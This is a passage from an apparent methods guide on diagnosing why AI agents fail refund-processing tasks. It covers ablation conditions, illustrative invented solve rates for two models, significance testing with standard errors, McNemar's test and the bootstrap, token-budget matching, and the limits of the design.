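4. No-context control: the model responds once with the order record but without the policy.

The tester also runs the full agent in a second harness, because the first one may suit the model badly.

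The conditions need the same grader. If a program checked the shop's records for the agents while a person judged the single answers, part of any gap in scores could come from the grading. To avoid this, the model can write its refund call as text in the last two conditions, and a program can run that call on a copy of the shop's records.

The solve rates below are invented. They describe two models that would tie on a leaderboard using the first harness.

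| Invented solve rates (%) | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent, first harness | 30 | 30 |
| Full agent, second harness | 46 | 33 |
| Informed agent, first harness | 68 | 41 |
| Single answer | 62 | 20 |
| No-context control | 6 | 12 |

Model V gains 38 points when the tester supplies the information, so its main problem is probably getting the right pages into its context. The second harness recovers 16 of those points, which suggests that the first harness has a poor search tool or drops pages too early. But the second harness may also allow more steps, so the tester should also swap only the search tool. Oracle information can overstate a retrieval problem, so the tester could add the wrong pages that V's searches usually return and see how much of the 38-point gain remains.

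Model W still fails 59 of the 100 tasks when its first prompt contains the right pages, so better search would not fix most of its failures. Its single answers are only 8 points better than its answers without the policy, which suggests that W learns little from the policy in one pass. W may instead understand the policy but make mistakes in the amount or the call.

Working in steps with tools raises W's solve rate from 20% to 41%. This gain has several possible causes, and testing each one requires its own extra run.

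| Possible reason for the gain | Extra run to test it |
|---|---|
| Feedback: the payment tool rejects a wrong amount and the agent corrects it | Informed agent with tools that accept every call without comment |
| Extra attempts: the agent revises a bad first decision | Several single answers, with a majority vote |
| More reasoning: the agent writes more before it finishes | Single answer with a higher token limit |
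| Output format: W writes better calls through the tool interface | Single answer in two or more formats |

Model V's corresponding gain is only 6 points. Patel and colleagues saw larger changes from the format alone, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from this gain without these extra runs.

The tester should also compare results task by task. Even if V scores higher on average as an informed agent, it might fail ten tasks that it solves when asked for a single answer. On those tasks, V can evidently reach the right decision from the policy, so the problem is probably in the tool calls or the harness.

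BFCL's method can test the tool calls directly. The tester tells the model to refund $80 on order 4417 and checks only the call. Similarly, *Planning, Creation, Usage* (2024) gives the model the correct plan and tool names and scores only the inputs. To test memory, the tester can put the policy at the start of a long conversation about other parcels and see whether the solve rate falls. If it does, logs of the full prompts will show whether the harness dropped the policy or the model overlooked it.

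### How large a gap has to be

A solve rate from 100 tasks is an estimate, because another 100 refund cases would give a somewhat different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a solve rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a solve rate of 30% on 100 tasks, that is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly lie up to two standard errors away, anywhere from 21% to 39%.

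A gap between two rates is even less certain. If the tester gave the full agent and the informed agent different sets of 100 tasks, the gap between W's 30% and 41% would have a standard error of 6.7 points. One set might have been easier, so the 11-point gap would be weak evidence that the information helped.

Using the same tasks in both conditions rules out that explanation. The tester can then compare only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose W solved 14 tasks only with the information and three only without it. The gap is still 11 points, but its standard error is now 4.0. If the information made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 1.3% under McNemar's test, which compares these two counts.

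But the gap would be the same if W solved 31 tasks only with the information and 20 only without it. The standard error would then be 7.1 points and the probability about 16%. The tester should therefore report both counts as well as the solve rates.

Some results change from run to run even under equivalent conditions. Kovalenko and Redchych compared runs of the same open models under conditions that turned out to make no difference, and between 22 and 147 of the 800 results changed. In another comparison, they added a simulated user who answers questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 then solved 84 conversations it had failed before and failed 49 it had solved, a net gain of 4.4 points (p = 0.003). Qwen3-8B's results changed more often, but its 71 gains and 74 losses almost cancelled out.

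Running each task several times reduces this noise, but five runs of 100 tasks are less informative than 500 different tasks. At a 30% solve rate, the variance of a single result is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Suppose 0.12 of this comes from differences in difficulty between tasks and 0.09 from chance within each task. Five runs would lower the standard error from 4.6 to 3.7 points, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 3.5. Repeats usually help more when measuring a gap, because much of the difference in difficulty cancels out.

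With repeated runs, each task has a solve rate in each condition, and the tester can average the differences across tasks. The tester can then use a paired bootstrap to estimate how uncertain that average is. This means repeatedly resampling the original set of tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average difference each time. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) used 2,000 resamples for every difference between models that it discusses.

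Detecting a small gap requires many tasks. If 17% of tasks change result between two conditions, a tester needs about 525 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. Checking many gaps also raises the chance of a false alarm. The two invented models have eight gaps in total, counting the harness comparison. If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be 34%.

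### Token budgets

An agent usually uses far more tokens than a model answering once, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two fair ways to compare systems, either by their performance with a fixed amount of resources or by the resources they use to reach similar performance.

It makes more sense to match conditions on the tokens the model writes, for example by allowing longer reasoning or several answers, and to report separately how many it reads. An agent rereads its history at every step, and in Kovalenko and Redchych's tests Claude Haiku 5.5 read about 68 tokens for each one it wrote. Padding a single prompt to match the agent's reading would only add distracting text. If matching isn't possible, the tester should at least report both numbers for every condition.

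The whole design can be inexpensive for short tasks. With five runs per task, the three agent conditions require 1,500 runs per model. Kovalenko and Redchych paid $51 to run Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 800 conversations, so 1,500 similar runs would cost about $96. Long programming tasks would cost far more.

### Where the design fails

The informed agent and the single answer both require a list of the information each task needs, and some tasks have no such list. If the shop asks an agent why refunds rose last month, the agent might look into faulty products, late deliveries or a change in policy, and each finding would affect what it should read next. If the tester supplied the documents a human analyst had used, the choice of documents would reveal much of the analyst's explanation.

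Supplying everything at the start can also prevent a task from testing the ability it was designed to test. In one group of BFCL tasks, the user leaves out a necessary detail and gives it in the next message, so the model should wait or ask. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) found that seven models did so in only 52% to 78% of such cases. An agent given that detail at the start could not make this mistake.

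Even without a complete list, the tester can put all the pages the agent opened during its run into a single prompt. If the model then answers correctly, the agent had found enough information and went wrong later. If it still fails, the pages may have been insufficient or the model may have misread them.

Other tasks change while the agent works. Liu and colleagues' survey describes environments that an agent can only partly see and that each action can change. In the refund case, the payment provider might reject the transfer because the customer's card has expired, and the agent would have to ask for another way to send the refund. A single prompt that leaves out the rejection makes the task impossible, while one that includes it removes the need to discover the problem. In either case, the gap between the informed agent and the single answer would depend on the tester's choice of prompt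 as well as the model.

For these tasks, the tester can instead edit the context before a single decision in a logged run. This tests the decision fairly, but only in a situation that one agent happened to reach. A different model might have checked the card first and never faced that decision.
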